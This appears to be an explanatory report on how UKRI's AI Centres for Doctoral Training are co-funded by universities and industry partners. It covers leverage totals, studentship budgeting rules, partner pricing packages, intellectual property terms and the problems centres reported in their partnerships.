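# Industry partnerships and co-funding in the UKRI AI Centres for Doctoral Training

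## What the centres are and who pays for them

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the United Kingdom's main public funder of research. It consists of seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK. It funds doctoral students partly through Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs). A CDT admits a cohort of students each year and teaches them together over four years while each also carries out a research project. In the older British model, a student joins a supervisor and takes few or no courses.

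In its 2023 call for centres in artificial intelligence, UKRI looked for at least ten new students a year over five years, a formal, assessed programme of taught courses, and a pool of about 20 to 40 supervisors. The grant lasts eight and a half years, which covers six months of preparation and five overlapping four-year cohorts. The host university holds the grant and awards the doctorates. A business cannot lead an application but can join as a project partner, an outside body that the application records as contributing to the centre.

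UKRI has run two competitions for AI centres. On 21 February 2019 it announced the first round's 16 centres at 14 universities, with Edinburgh and University College London hosting two each. Official documents often date this round to 2018, when the government committed the money. Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019) traced the plan to a review of the AI industry led by the computer scientist Wendy Hall, which had proposed 200 extra doctoral studentships a year. The centres were to train about 1,000 students in subjects from music to medical diagnosis.

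UKRI announced the second round of winners at the end of October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It named 12 centres "based at 16 universities", with the first students to start in the 2024 to 2025 academic year. The 16 includes universities that are only junior partners in centres led by others. Eleven universities lead a centre, which is the figure comparable to the first round's 14.

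The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven councils, ran a separate and much larger competition at about the same time, for centres across all its subjects. Five of the winning centres, announced in March 2024, also specialise in AI. They are not among the 28 centres described here, but ministers sometimes count them with the 12 from 2023, so a total for "17 new AI centres" covers two competitions. UKRI has since announced a smaller set of doctoral awards, with intakes from 2026. It says these will provide over £40m for about 320 studentships in AI, data science and the biosciences.

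### Three sources of support

A centre draws on its UKRI grant, its host university and its project partners. UKRI calls everything that does not come from UKRI "leverage". At a webinar in May 2023, it told applicants that leverage could come from the host university as well as from industry, civic or other partners (UKRI, 2023). A university that pays for two students in its own centre is therefore providing leverage. The term can mislead, because someone who reads that a centre has "leveraged" several million pounds will probably think of companies.

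The basic unit of a centre's budget is the studentship, the package that funds one doctoral student. It has three parts: a stipend to live on, the tuition fee, and a research training support grant (RTSG) for costs of the project such as conference travel and consumables. UKRI sorts a centre's students by who pays for this package:

- A UKRI-funded student receives at least half of the total studentship cost from the UKRI grant.
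- An incorporated student has a studentship paid from leverage, and must get the same training and support as a UKRI-funded student.
- An aligned student has funding that does not depend on the centre, and joins its activities at no cost to the grant. Students who pay their own way belong here, and UKRI does not count their money as leverage.

Universities and partners support the centres in cash or in kind. In its supplementary guidance for the 2023 competition, UKRI (2023) defined a cash contribution as money spent specifically for the centre, and an in-kind contribution as a benefit whose cost would exist without the centre. For example, a company contributes cash when it pays a student's stipend, and contributes in kind when it lets students use a laboratory it already runs. The salary of someone newly hired to work for the centre counts as cash, but an engineer already on the payroll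 who helps to supervise a student counts as an in-kind contribution.

Access to hospital records or a large computer may matter more to an AI student than a higher stipend, but the monetary value given for such in-kind support is an estimate. UKRI required applicants to put a value on each in-kind contribution, refused entries of £0 or £1, and asked that the value match the one in the partner's letter of support. The partner and applicant therefore agree on the figure themselves, usually without an invoice to base it on.

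UKRI and the applicants both have some reason to count partner contributions generously. The Treasury expected UKRI to achieve "significant leverage" on the 2023 investment, and UKRI passed that expectation on to applicants, although it set no minimum for the AI centres.

### Reading the first round's totals

According to UKRI, the first round combined £100m of its own money with £78m promised by project partners and £23m promised by universities. More than 300 partner organisations were involved. Together, partners and universities promised £1.01 for each pound from UKRI.

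Press reports wrongly described the £78m as industry money. In February 2019 Times Higher Education attributed it to "industry partners including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Rolls-Royce", and that October its *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019) again reported "£78 million from industry". The partners were not all companies. UKRI's own short list of them begins with the NHS, and the University of Bath (2019) named the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, and the Church of England among the partners in its centre. The £78m was not all money either, since Bath's announcement, made on the same day as the first press report, described it as coming "in cash or in-kind contributions". None of the published totals shows how much of it was cash from companies.

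The cash part may have been modest. At a webinar in January 2023, UKRI (2023) told applicants that earlier CDTs had typically attracted leverage of 20 to 40 per cent of the UKRI investment, and that these figures had informed the business case for the new round. UKRI's published totals put leverage in the first AI round at 101 per cent. AI centres may have done much better than CDTs in other subjects, or the 20 to 40 per cent may count only cash, the one kind of leverage UKRI asked for on the form it used at that stage to gauge what applicants expected. If the second explanation is right, and if the AI centres were typical, more than half of the first round's £101m was in kind. This is a guess from two figures that are hard to reconcile, and UKRI does not appear to have published the split between cash and in-kind contributions that would test it.

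### The second round: £110m or £71m?

There are two official figures for partner support in the second round. When UKRI announced its £117m in October 2023, it said a further £110m had come "from all partners" in cash or in kind. On 17 April 2024 the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee by letter that the same £117m had attracted £71m of support from project partners, including funding for over 300 students (Donelan, 2024). She did not mention the £110m.

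The missing £39m is probably university money. The best evidence is a parliamentary written answer from December 2023, *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2023), in which Camrose, replying for the same department, attributed the £110m to "industry, universities and other sources". The larger figure therefore includes university contributions, and UKRI's "all partners" must have included universities too.

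It is less certain that the £71m excludes universities. Donelan described the partners as coming from "business, public and third sectors", which could just about include universities. But she also said that partners were putting £31m into EPSRC's five AI centres alongside £37m of government funding, or 84p per government pound. UKRI's *1 billion doctoral training investment announced* gives totals for all 65 EPSRC centres and separates universities from other partners. UKRI's councils put in about £486m, universities £169m, and business, public-sector and charity partners £420m, leaving aside £16m from the Ministry of Defence. That is 86p per UKRI pound from partners alone, or £1.21 with universities included. Donelan's 84p is much closer to the first figure, which suggests that her "partners" excludes universities, although the five AI centres may not resemble the other 60.

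The £39m gap is also a plausible size for the universities' contribution. It would amount to 33p for every pound from UKRI, compared with 23p in the first AI round and 35p in the EPSRC competition.

No published source states that universities contributed £39m to the second round, so this remains an inference. UKRI may have revised the partners' total downwards between October and April, or the two figures may treat in-kind support differently, since Donelan did not say whether her figure includes it. UKRI could probably settle most of the question from its own files, because each applicant's cost form has separate rows for money from the university and from project partners.

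The table sets out the ratios on each figure.

| Competition, and whose support the figure counts | UKRI money | Outside support | Outside support per UKRI pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI round, project partners only | £100m | £78m | £0.78 |
| First AI round, partners and universities | £100m | £101m | £1.01 |
| Second AI round, Donelan's figure for project partners | £117m | £71m | £0.61 |
| Second AI round, UKRI's figure for "all partners" | £117m | £110m | £0.94 |
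| EPSRC competition 2024, project partners only | £486m | £420m | £0.86 |
| EPSRC competition 2024, partners and universities | £486m | £589m | £1.21 |

If the inference about universities is right, project partners' support fell by 9 per cent, from £78m in the first round to £71m in the second, while UKRI's own spending rose by 17 per cent. On that reading, partners contributed 61p for each pound UKRI spent, down from 78p, and larger university contributions made up part of the difference. In that case, comparing the first round's £78m with the second round's £110m gives a misleading 41 per cent rise in partners' support.

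### One centre's figures

Totals for a single centre need the same care. *Imperial to train more leaders in artificial intelligence thanks to UKRI funding* (Brogan), the college's own announcement, reported that UKRI would contribute £7.1m to Imperial College London's first-round centre in AI for healthcare, and that money from industry partners and Imperial would bring the centre's worth to £20m. The remaining £12.9m from industry and Imperial combined is £1.82 for each UKRI pound, nearly twice the average for the round.

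The average first-round centre received about £6.3m from UKRI and about the same from other sources. Imperial's UKRI grant was only a little above that average, and nearly all of the centre's extra funding came from other sources. But Brogan did not separate Imperial's contribution from the companies', or cash from in-kind support, so the £12.9m cannot be converted into a number of students.

The University of Sheffield announced its centre for speech and language technologies in the same round, with a total of "over £8 million" from UKRI, the university and partners such as Google and Amazon. If Sheffield's UKRI grant was near the average, its outside support was around £2m, less than a sixth of Imperial's. Medical partners may well have more to give, such as equipment and clinicians' time. Sheffield may also have left in-kind support out of its total while Imperial included it. A fair ranking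 of the two centres would require a breakdown of each one's cash and in-kind contributions by source.

### Promises and receipts

All of these sums are promises. In the notes to its 2023 to 2024 awards data, UKRI (2024) explained that it records project partners at application, with the applicants' own estimate of each contribution's value. A partner's contribution stays in the headline total even if the partner later cuts its budget or closes its UK laboratory. Students might not notice a missing contribution, because UKRI expects host universities to underwrite partners' support by ensuring that a viable centre goes ahead whether or not that support arrives.

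As of December 2026, there appears to be no public figure for what partners have actually paid or provided in either round. UKRI's survey of the 2023 centres for the academic year 2024/25, which closed in January 2026, had sections on recruitment, training, impacts and international eligibility, but none on contributions received. The recruitment section was the closest, since UKRI used it to ask about UKRI-funded, incorporated and aligned students in the latest cohort. A published count of incorporated students would at least show how many full studentships universities and partners were paying for, though it would leave out in-kind contributions.

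An outside evaluation may eventually do better. In January 2025 UKRI awarded the consultancy Frontier Economics a £499,060 contract to assess EPSRC's AI investments from 2013 to 2029 (UKRI, 2025). The plan has three phases: an impact evaluation of spending up to 2024, due for completion in 2024/5; a check on the health of the UK's AI research and industry in 2026; and a full evaluation, due for publication in 2029/30. That is before the last students of the second round, who start in autumn 2028, are due to finish in 2032.

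## How a centre's budget is built under the 2018 and 2023 rules

An applicant multiplies the number of students by the cost of a studentship, then works out how much of the total UKRI will pay. The university and its partners have to cover the rest. UKRI set a minimum for that share in 2018 but not for the AI centres in 2023, though it still expected outside support.

The fullest account of the 2018 rules is EPSRC's (2018) call document for a larger competition that ran alongside the AI one. The same minimums applied to the AI centres. EPSRC described the two competitions as "one call" and gave a single list of requirements in its slides for the *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* (2018), a briefing for applicants to both.

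### The 2018 minimum

Each application had to meet three conditions on money and numbers:

- The centre would train at least 50 students, normally ten a year for five years.
- It would ask UKRI for no more than the cost of 40 studentships.
- Sources outside UKRI would pay at least 20 per cent of all studentship costs, including the equivalent of ten students' full stipends and fees.

EPSRC warned that it would reject any application that fell short, without sending it to reviewers.

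At UKRI's minimum rates for 2018/19, four years of one studentship cost at least £59,108 for the stipend and £17,040 for the fee, a total of £76,148, plus the RTSG, for which UKRI set no rate. If S is the full cost of one studentship, including the RTSG, fifty students cost 50S. UKRI paid up to 40S and others had to find the remaining 10S, or about £760,000 plus ten students' RTSG. The first two rows of the table show ways to divide that cost, and the third shows the largest number of students that UKRI's 40S could help to fund.

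| Arrangement | Students paid for by UKRI alone | Students paid for half by UKRI, half by others | Students paid for by others alone | UKRI pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students, separate studentships | 40 | 0 | 10 | 40S | 10S |
| 50 students, some shared studentships | 30 | 20 | 0 | 40S | 10S |
| 80 students, all shared studentships | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40S | 40S |

The first two arrangements cost everyone the same. The first suits partners that can each pay for a whole studentship, and the second suits partners that can manage half. In the first, the ten students whom others pay for are incorporated students, while in the second all 50 are UKRI-funded. (The labels vary between schemes. UKRI (2025) confirmed that it had replaced "incorporated" with "aligned" for EPSRC's 2023 centres, and only for those.)

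The third row follows from the 50 per cent rule. A student who receives any studentship money from the grant must receive at least half of S from it, so 40S can support at most 80 students, and only if other funders contribute another 40S. Those funders would have to pay the full cost of any additional students.

The rule also restricts what a partner can pay for. EPSRC let funders split a studentship by its parts, so that one could pay the stipend and another the fee. But the stipend made up more than three quarters of the minimum cost. If a partner paid all of it, UKRI's share would fall below half unless the student's RTSG came to more than about £42,000 over the four years. With a smaller RTSG, UKRI has to pay part of the stipend. An offer of 60 per cent of a studentship exceeds the limit for a shared studentship but does not cover a whole one. The university could spend the extra 10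 per cent on another student if the partner agreed. The timing of payments is more flexible, because UKRI confirmed in 2023 that it measures its share over all four years. A partner can therefore pay everything for two years and UKRI everything for the other two.

For a centre with more than 50 students, the outside share had to be higher than 20 per cent, because UKRI paid at most 40S. A centre with 60 students therefore had to raise 20S, a third of the total. More generous terms for students also increased the minimum outside contribution. An extra £2,000 a year for every student added £8,000 to S, and therefore £80,000 to the minimum for a centre of 50. A larger RTSG also increased the minimum, but courses for a whole cohort did not, because EPSRC treated them as a cost of running the centre, which UKRI could pay in full.

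The minimum had to be in cash, and EPSRC applied the 20 per cent test only to money for stipends, fees and RTSG. A university could pay for all ten studentships itself, so a centre could pass every test without a contribution from any company. At the minimum rates, the compulsory stipends and fees for all 16 AI centres come to about £12m, so the rule accounts for little of the £101m that partners and universities promised in the first round.

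### What changed in 2023

UKRI kept the minimum for EPSRC's centres but dropped it for the AI centres because it considered the possible partners across its whole range of subjects too varied for a single threshold. It also dropped the ceiling of 40 studentships. Applicants could request any number from UKRI, although it expected a total of 50 students and wanted a full justification for more.

The 50 per cent rule still applied, so in a centre with 50 UKRI-funded students, UKRI's share of the studentship bill could be anywhere between 25S and 50S. S had risen. At the 2023/24 minimum rates in UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders*, four years of stipend and fees cost £93,336.

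An applicant could request the full 50S, but this would probably have been unwise. In the call for applications, UKRI said it "strongly expected" both cash and in-kind support from elsewhere. The Treasury's expectation applied to the investment as a whole, and UKRI asked each centre to contribute as far as its subject allowed. UKRI would work with the centres on these contributions throughout the grant, and new partners could join after a centre had opened. An applicant could therefore begin with modest commitments and a plan to find more.

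Panels considered leverage as part of value for money, one of five points under the "Resources and management" criterion. That criterion was one of five with equal weight. UKRI also said it would judge partners' engagement by what it added to the training, "not its monetary value". Under these rules, the amount of outside money could change a score only slightly, though panels may have given it more weight in practice.

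In 2023 the only guide figure UKRI offered was the 20 to 40 per cent typical of earlier centres. The 2018 call document at one point gave the minimum as "20–40%", although EPSRC applied a minimum of 20 per cent. The 2018 figure was a share of total studentship costs, while the 2023 figure was a rate "against the UKRI investment", which also pays for staff and courses.

A 2018 centre that raised exactly 10S covered 20 per cent of its studentship costs. The same 10S was equal to 25 per cent of the 40S that UKRI paid for studentships. If UKRI also paid 20S for staff and courses, the 10S was equal to 17 per cent of its total grant.

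The headline totals also include in-kind support, which the guide figure may not. The two are comparable only if they count the same kinds of support from the same sources and divide by the same UKRI spending. On a £10m grant, 20 to 40 per cent is £2m to £4m, which in cash would pay for roughly 20 to 40 studentships at 2023 rates. If in-kind support counts, an applicant might reach that amount through a few partners that provide valuable data or computers without funding any students.

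### What counts as leverage

UKRI left the form of partners' contributions largely open in 2023. Many partners could pay small sums into a shared fund, or several small companies could share one studentship. A partner could pay 20 per cent of a studentship or all of it. Overseas partners' money counted if it supported students based in the UK. UKRI told an applicant that a partner with much to offer in kind but little cash would not be a problem, and that the partner's commitment and the benefit to students mattered more.

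It was stricter about what universities could claim. A studentship counted as a cash contribution if the university paid for it from its own funds, but not if the money came from another UKRI grant. Universities also could not count college fees, students' own money, or the income they gave up by charging overseas students the home fee.

UKRI's advice on university overheads was less consistent. In its costing guidance, UKRI said that overheads "can be considered as a contribution", but at the May 2023 webinar it said they could not count as leverage. In both cases, it told applicants to leave overheads out of the cost form and mention them, if at all, in the university's supporting statement.

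Students who stay on a partner's payroll need a separate calculation. Suppose a company pays an employee £45,000 a year during the doctorate, while the centre's other students receive the 2023/24 minimum stipend of £18,622. UKRI counts £18,622 of the salary as a cash contribution each year and the other £26,378 as in kind, although the company pays the full salary in money.

### Costs the university absorbs

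UKRI advertised the 2023 grants as paying "100% of the full economic cost", which normally means everything an activity costs a university, including its buildings and central services. But UKRI excluded those two items, which it calls estates and indirect costs, so in effect it paid in full only for a limited list of costs.

It also excluded the time academics spend supervising students. If each of 50 students sees a supervisor for one hour a week, 45 weeks a year, that comes to 9,000 hours over the life of the centre, not counting time spent reading drafts. The university does not bear all of this cost, because tuition fees contribute to it. UKRI does pay for the time a director or manager spends running the centre.

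UKRI would not pay for any item worth more than £10,000 including VAT, or for cheaper items that the centre meant to combine into one asset above that price. This was a particular difficulty in AI because it ruled out most servers suitable for training large models. A centre could, however, budget for access to computing facilities. If the university or a partner lent machines, the value counted as in-kind leverage.

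### Partners' letters

Each project partner had to put its commitment in a signed letter, and the rules for these letters hardly changed between 2018 and 2023. The partner had to explain what it hoped to gain, how it would improve the training, how it had helped to develop the bid, and what resources it would provide. The signatory had to be senior enough to authorise the commitment.

UKRI refused letters that offered only general support and did not want letters that merely confirmed a seat on an advisory board. An organisation that would receive money from the grant, such as an overseas university that charges for hosting a student, could not be a project partner, but applicants could include up to three letters from such organisations under a separate heading. In 2023 UKRI also expected a partner that had signed up to several successful bids to honour its commitments to all of them.

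A centre can win its grant before any partner is under contract to pay. At the May 2023 webinar, an applicant quoted their university's position that a partner's letter is not a contract, and UKRI did not dispute this. UKRI wanted applicants to explain how they would reach agreement with partners on intellectual property, but it did not require signed collaboration agreements at the time of application.

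### Underwriting

The host university covers that risk by promising to underwrite partner contributions. In 2018, EPSRC required the university to guarantee the minimum cash support, equivalent to ten studentships, whoever was supposed to provide it. If partners had offered 15 studentships and all of them withdrew, the university had to replace only ten.

In 2023 UKRI set no minimum to guarantee. It asked universities to underwrite enough for the centre to deliver a "minimum viable product", but did not define the phrase. The most natural reading is that the university must be able to run the centre at the smallest size UKRI would accept, normally 50 students. On that reading, a university that asked UKRI for 40 full studentships was guaranteeing ten more, at a cost of at least £933,000, and one that asked for 45 was guaranteeing five. A host should settle the amount before it signs, because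 it may have to replace that much partner money.

A partner's contribution can fall short even if it pays everything it promised. UKRI told applicants to cost everything at 2023/24 rates and said it would add an allowance for inflation to its own grant. The minimum stipend and fee for a student who began in autumn 2024 come to £76,852 over the first three years, compared with £70,002 at the 2023/24 rates. If a partner agreed to fund that student with a fixed sum based on the older rates, the university would probably have to pay the remaining £6,850. The contract also needs to address sick pay and parental leave, because UKRI makes whoever funds an incorporated student responsible for them.

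### Awards since 2025

UKRI now issues new funding of this kind as "doctoral focal awards", a category set out in its *Doctoral training investment framework*. Co-funding rules vary between awards. For awards in nuclear skills, UKRI (2025) set a target over the life of the grant of 40 per cent from government, 40 per cent from partners and 20 per cent from host organisations. Each award must train at least 40 students, but UKRI will pay for the equivalent of at most 32, so others must cover 20 per cent of studentship costs, as in 2018. The host must underwrite enough studentships to reach 40. By contrast, UKRI's 2026 *Doctoral focal award* call, for doctorates that aim to create new companies, has no formal requirement for secured co-investment.

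UKRI is also testing a relaxation of the 50 per cent rule in the nuclear competition, so that partners can pay more than half the cost of a student who receives UKRI money. The rule still applies to UKRI's other training grants, including those of the AI centres. UKRI announced that, from 1 October 2026, new agreements to share a student's costs must take account of absences and extensions.

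## What partners pay, what they receive and where partnerships fail

UKRI leaves each centre to agree its own terms with partners. Partners' contributions range from an afternoon's talk to about £188,000 for one student. Published prices suggest that paying more does not reliably give a partner more say over the research.

### Support without a studentship

The lightest form of partnership is a guest lecture. Sheffield's centre for speech and language technologies (the SLT CDT) invites companies to speak at its annual conference and in two seminar series, one on industrial research and entrepreneurship and the other on responsible research. The company gives a few hours of an employee's time and meets possible recruits. In *Partners*, Edinburgh's centre for natural language processing (the UKRI CDT in NLP) also recommends lectures as a way to interest people in a company's problems.

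An organisation can instead share data, software or hardware. Legasee, a charity that films interviews with British military veterans, let Sheffield's third cohort work on its recordings for six months, until March 2022. The Sheffield SLT CDT reported that two teams of students used speech and language technology to make the archive easier to search. The students got to work with difficult recordings, full of accents, codenames and military terms, and Legasee received help it probably could not have bought.

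A placement requires more of the host, which has to find a suitable problem and supervise the student. In return, the host gets a trained researcher for a limited time. Sheffield's students usually go on placement in their third or final year, when they can contribute most. Most of Edinburgh's NLP students do at least one internship.

A company that co-supervises a student gives up an employee's time over several years. In return, it learns of results early and can influence what the student does next. Sheffield accepts co-supervision as in-kind support from organisations that pay nothing, and many of its paying sponsors also join regular technical meetings.

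### The price of a studentship

Sheffield, Edinburgh and Nottingham have each published prices for a four-year studentship.

| Package | Partner pays over four years | Student | Partner's say over the topic | Intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, tier one | £46,000 | Home or overseas | Proposes the project and helps to design it | Individually negotiated agreement |
| Sheffield, tier two | £23,000 | Home or overseas | Low level of input | No individual agreement advertised |
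| Edinburgh, Gold | About £188,000 | Overseas | Agrees the topic with the supervisor | Unlimited, non-exclusive licence |
| Edinburgh, Silver | About £95,000 | UK or EU | Agrees the topic with the supervisor | Non-exclusive licence for internal research and development |
| Edinburgh, Bronze | About £50,000 | UK | Topic only partly relevant to the partner | Non-exclusive licence for internal research and development |
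| Nottingham, 2023 bid | £56,000 | Home | Helps to write the theme and shape the project | Early access to results |

At Sheffield, the research focuses on a tier-one sponsor's application, and the sponsor can host the student for internships. A tier-two sponsor is entitled to less of the student's time, and Sheffield does not list internships among the benefits of that tier. The student receives the same stipend and training budget under both tiers. At the 2023/24 minimum rates, a contribution of £46,000 was 49 per cent of four years' stipend and fees, so UKRI could still pay half.

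Paying either sum does not guarantee a company a student. Sheffield's students spent their first six months in training while companies submitted project ideas. The students then chose a project and began research in April. Academics and students worked with the company to turn its idea into a doctoral project. Sheffield encouraged companies that wanted to fund only one project to propose several, to make it more likely that a student would choose one.

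Edinburgh's prices for students starting in 2021 depend heavily on where the student lives. Gold and Silver sponsors have the same say over the topic, but a Gold sponsor pays about £93,000 more. Higher overseas fees probably explain most of the difference, although the Gold sponsor also gets a broader licence. Edinburgh presented Gold as a way to reach a larger pool of talent, since government money mostly goes to UK residents. A Bronze sponsor pays about half as much as a Silver one and accepts a less relevant topic. The centre's managers must also approve the source of the other half of the funding. For contributions below £50,000, Edinburgh recommends a donation, which needs only a one-page letter but doesn't give the donor a licence.

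A company with about £50,000 to spend could therefore expect much more control over the topic at Sheffield than at Edinburgh, unless it negotiated different terms. Sheffield used UKRI and university money to cover the rest of the cost of projects designed around a company's needs. Edinburgh's standard packages gave that much influence only to companies that paid for the whole studentship. Sheffield's offer is better value for the company, but Edinburgh's Silver package adds a whole student to the centre and leaves UKRI's money free for other projects.

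The Nottingham price comes from TOLERANCE AI CDT's *Information for Potential Partners*, written for a proposed centre in trustworthy and responsible AI. UKRI was to pay the other half of a £111,850 studentship. Partners would host students on placements and help interview and select them, and companies that could not afford a half-share could split one. The bid appears to have failed, since Nottingham was not among the 16 universities in UKRI's list of winners that October. The price is evidence only of what a bidder thought companies would pay.

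### Intellectual property and publication

Edinburgh's sponsors get a non-exclusive licence to use the results rather than ownership of them, so a competitor can obtain a licence too. Silver and Bronze sponsors can use the results in their own research and development, but would need a further agreement to sell a product based on them.

The university may not own the results either. Under the University of Edinburgh's *University Policy on Student Intellectual Property Rights* (2024), students keep the rights to their work unless the university has a specific reason to take them, such as a collaborative studentship with a company. The university therefore has to settle ownership with the student before it can promise rights to a sponsor. Interface's *Studentship Agreement* (2025), a template for Scottish universities, deals with this by making the student a party to the contract alongside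 the university and the company.

The University of York prefers to negotiate commercial licences towards the end of a project or afterwards, when it can judge what the results are worth. The original contract can include an option that sets out how those negotiations will work. York keeps the right to use the results for teaching and non-commercial research, and the student keeps the copyright in the thesis. These terms matter to prospective partners of SAINTS, York's second-round centre for the safety of autonomous systems.

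Sheffield told sponsors that it would take "a reasonable approach to publication", such as seeking the sponsor's prior approval and removing sensitive information. Depending on the wording of the centre's standard agreement, a right of approval might allow a company to block a paper, or only to delay it while the student removes confidential details. Both the sponsor and the student should read the agreement before they commit.

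Some other doctoral programmes are stricter. The SWBio DTP, a biosciences programme in south-west England, does not let sponsors veto publication but allows delays for patent filing. UKRI's *Flexibilities with training grants* sets conditions for industrial studentships funded by the Medical Research Council: the university keeps the intellectual property, the student publishes without restriction, and the partner agrees that project data can be made public. Those conditions do not apply to the AI centres, but a more general rule in UKRI's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Training Grant* (2025) does. It bars other funders from attaching conditions to a student's award that conflict with UKRI's own.

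### Which partners have contributed

A centre's partner list can include both companies that have paid for several students and companies that have only promised to help. The University of Sheffield, for example, named seven partners when its centre launched in 2019, including Google, Amazon and NHS Digital. The centre's later list has 35 organisations, including all of the original seven except Google. But Sheffield names only eight companies as co-sponsors of students in its first four cohorts. The other 27 partners may have given talks, data or advice, or nothing yet.

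Sheffield SLT CDT's *Using NLP to Resolve Mismatches Between Jobseekers and Positions in Recruitment*, a catalogue of theses named after its first entry, had 25 entries by November 2026. Thirteen list an industry partner or supporter, though one of these is the Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre, which is part of the University of Sheffield. The proportion fell with each cohort, from six of six in the first to four of eight in the second, three of eight in the third and none of three in the fourth. Companies may have become harder to attract, but the numbers are small, most of the fourth cohort is missing, and Sheffield has said elsewhere that companies were sponsoring students in that cohort.

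The catalogue also suggests that sponsors rarely recruit the students they support. Ten of the 13 entries with a partner list the student's later employers. Only one student appears to have gone to work for his partner, the media company ZOO Digital, and he has since moved to another firm. Companies that sponsor students mainly to hire them therefore can't count on doing so.

Some contributions do not appear in the catalogue. The catalogue lists no partner for a thesis on numerical reasoning, but the Sheffield SLT CDT reported that the student who wrote it had done two internships at Amazon and one at Huawei.

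The table separates contributions that a centre has described from names alone.

| Centre | Organisation | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, speech and language | Amazon | Sponsored a named student and hosted interns |
| Sheffield, speech and language | 3M, Apple, Toshiba, Tribepad, ZOO Digital | Each sponsored at least one named student |
| Sheffield, speech and language | Huawei | Listed as a co-sponsor; hosted an intern |
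| Sheffield, speech and language | Meta | Listed as a co-sponsor; partner on two theses |
| Sheffield, speech and language | Legasee | Provided recordings for a group project |
| Sheffield, speech and language | Google, NHS Digital | Named as partners at the launch |
| Edinburgh, NLP | BBC, Microsoft, Nvidia | On the partner list; individual roles not given |
| Bath, accountable and transparent AI | Rolls-Royce, Financial Conduct Authority, Church of England | Named as partners at the launch |

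The University of Bath's centre had more than 30 partners at its launch, including other universities. In *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Digital Media Inclusion*, the University of Surrey promised that its second-round centre would work with more than 50 organisations, from large technology companies to user groups, but did not name them. Such totals show little about how much money or time partners contribute. The same is true of the partner lists of the two centres devoted to AI safety, SAINTS and the first-round centre in Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial.

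### Where partnerships fail

On 14 July 2022, UKRI invited representatives of the 16 first-round centres to discuss what they had learned. UKRI (2022) summarised their complaints about working with industry but did not record how many centres shared each one.

The most serious problem was that companies made commitments at the start and then did not keep them, with "no mechanism to pull them back". UKRI's later answers only partly address this. In 2023 it told applicants that universities must eventually have collaboration agreements with their industrial partners. Underwriting protects students, but the university has to cover the shortfall.

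A well-drafted contract can give the university more protection against a sponsor withdrawing. The SWBio DTP commits sponsors to their full contribution at the outset and does not let them leave merely because their priorities have changed. The university's potential loss also depends on when the sponsor pays. Interface's template provides for payments at the start of a studentship and on its first three anniversaries. If a Sheffield tier-one sponsor paid in four equal instalments and stopped after the first, the university would be £34,500 short. Sheffield also accepts a single payment, which would remove this risk if made at the start.

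A company has no contractual obligation to a centre until it signs an agreement. That may happen years after it writes a letter of support, because a centre recruits its final cohort long after it applies for the grant. The university can limit the damage from a company that never signs by waiting for a signature before it offers the sponsored project to students.

Placements were "particularly hard" to arrange, partly because of intellectual property. A host company may want to own whatever an intern produces, while the student needs to use the work in a thesis and the university may have promised rights to a different sponsor. The representatives said they could not keep up with these questions without specialist support inside the university. UKRI decided not to assess applicants' intellectual property policies and left universities and partners to find "the most sensible approach", which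 does not help centres without access to a good contracts team.

UKRI's 2025 terms have added to the work. They apply to existing grants as well as new ones, and require universities to check collaborators before work begins and again if the risks change. Every collaboration agreement must also include clauses on national security, whatever the technology.

Visas created difficulties for international students who wanted placements, and UKRI offered no help with them in its 2023 answers. It set no limit on how long a student could spend with a partner, provided the student lived in the UK for most of the doctorate. It would let a centre use a student's RTSG to pay for a justified stay with a partner abroad.

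Other students did not want to lose momentum in their research. Sheffield's practice of sending students in their third or final year may make this worse, since it interrupts them just as they need to finish. An extension can replace the lost months, but a student may still fall behind competitors in a fast-moving subject.

The representatives also found UKRI's rules on stipends during internships unclear, and said that some students suspended their stipends while others did not. Guidance already existed. EPSRC's *Placements and Internships flowchart* (2021) set out these rules:

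- If the placement is part of the thesis research, the student stays on the stipend and gets no extension.
- If it is one of the research councils' policy internships, the university extends the student's funding.
- If it is any other placement and the host pays the student, or if it is unrelated to the student's field, the university suspends the studentship.
- If it is relevant to the student's field but not part of the thesis, and nobody else pays the student, the grant holder chooses between suspension, a funded extension and no change.

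The last rule explains much of the inconsistency, because two centres could treat identical placements differently and both comply. In 2023 UKRI confirmed that a student could keep the stipend during a relevant placement, and UKRI's *Internships and placements* now lets grant holders approve or refuse placements without consulting EPSRC. This guidance makes decisions quicker, but centres can still differ. Each centre should publish its own policy so that students know what income they will have before they accept an offer.

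The representatives asked UKRI to moderate its expectations, saying that leverage from industry was "now more difficult than ever" to obtain. One comment called it "false optimism" to hope that universities could find the extra money to maintain student numbers as costs rose. UKRI dropped the minimum contribution for the AI centres the following year, though it gave a different reason.

UKRI's rule on absences, in force since October 2026, may make companies more cautious. UKRI (2025) said that a company paying half of a new studentship would also "broadly" have to pay half the cost of parental and paid sick leave. This is fairer to universities, but a company can no longer be sure of the full cost when it signs.

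### After the last cohort

A centre may still offer studentships after admitting the last cohort on its UKRI grant, but fewer of them and without the full training programme. Sheffield admitted its final cohort in September 2023. It advertised two places for September 2025, and University of Sheffield's *Two Fully-funded PhD Studentships in Spoken Language Technologies* described the successful applicants as "affiliated" members of the centre. Sheffield SLT CDT's *application guide* told candidates to apply for a standard PhD rather than a CDT option, and to name the centre as their source of funding.

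The Sheffield SLT CDT had funding for one student starting in September 2026. It covered a stipend of £25,305, all fees for a home or international student, and £2,500 a year for research costs, but lasted three and a half years instead of four. The student could join the centre's events and use its workspace, but would follow the university's ordinary doctoral training programme.

In an earlier advert, apparently from 2022, the Sheffield SLT CDT offered a postgraduate diploma, four years of training with a cohort and support for internships, and said that industry partners supported many of the projects. The 2026 advert mentioned neither internships nor an industry partner. Sheffield did not explain whether UKRI, the university or sponsors funded the new place.

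Queen Mary University of London hosted a first-round centre in AI and music. For autumn 2026, its Centre for Digital Music advertised one studentship reserved for a UK home student. Applicants could also compete for three awards for underrepresented groups, open across the science and engineering faculty, or for up to five nominations for Chinese government scholarships. Others could bring funding from their own countries or fund themselves. The centre did not list company sponsorship as a funding route.

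## How to judge whether partners shape doctoral research

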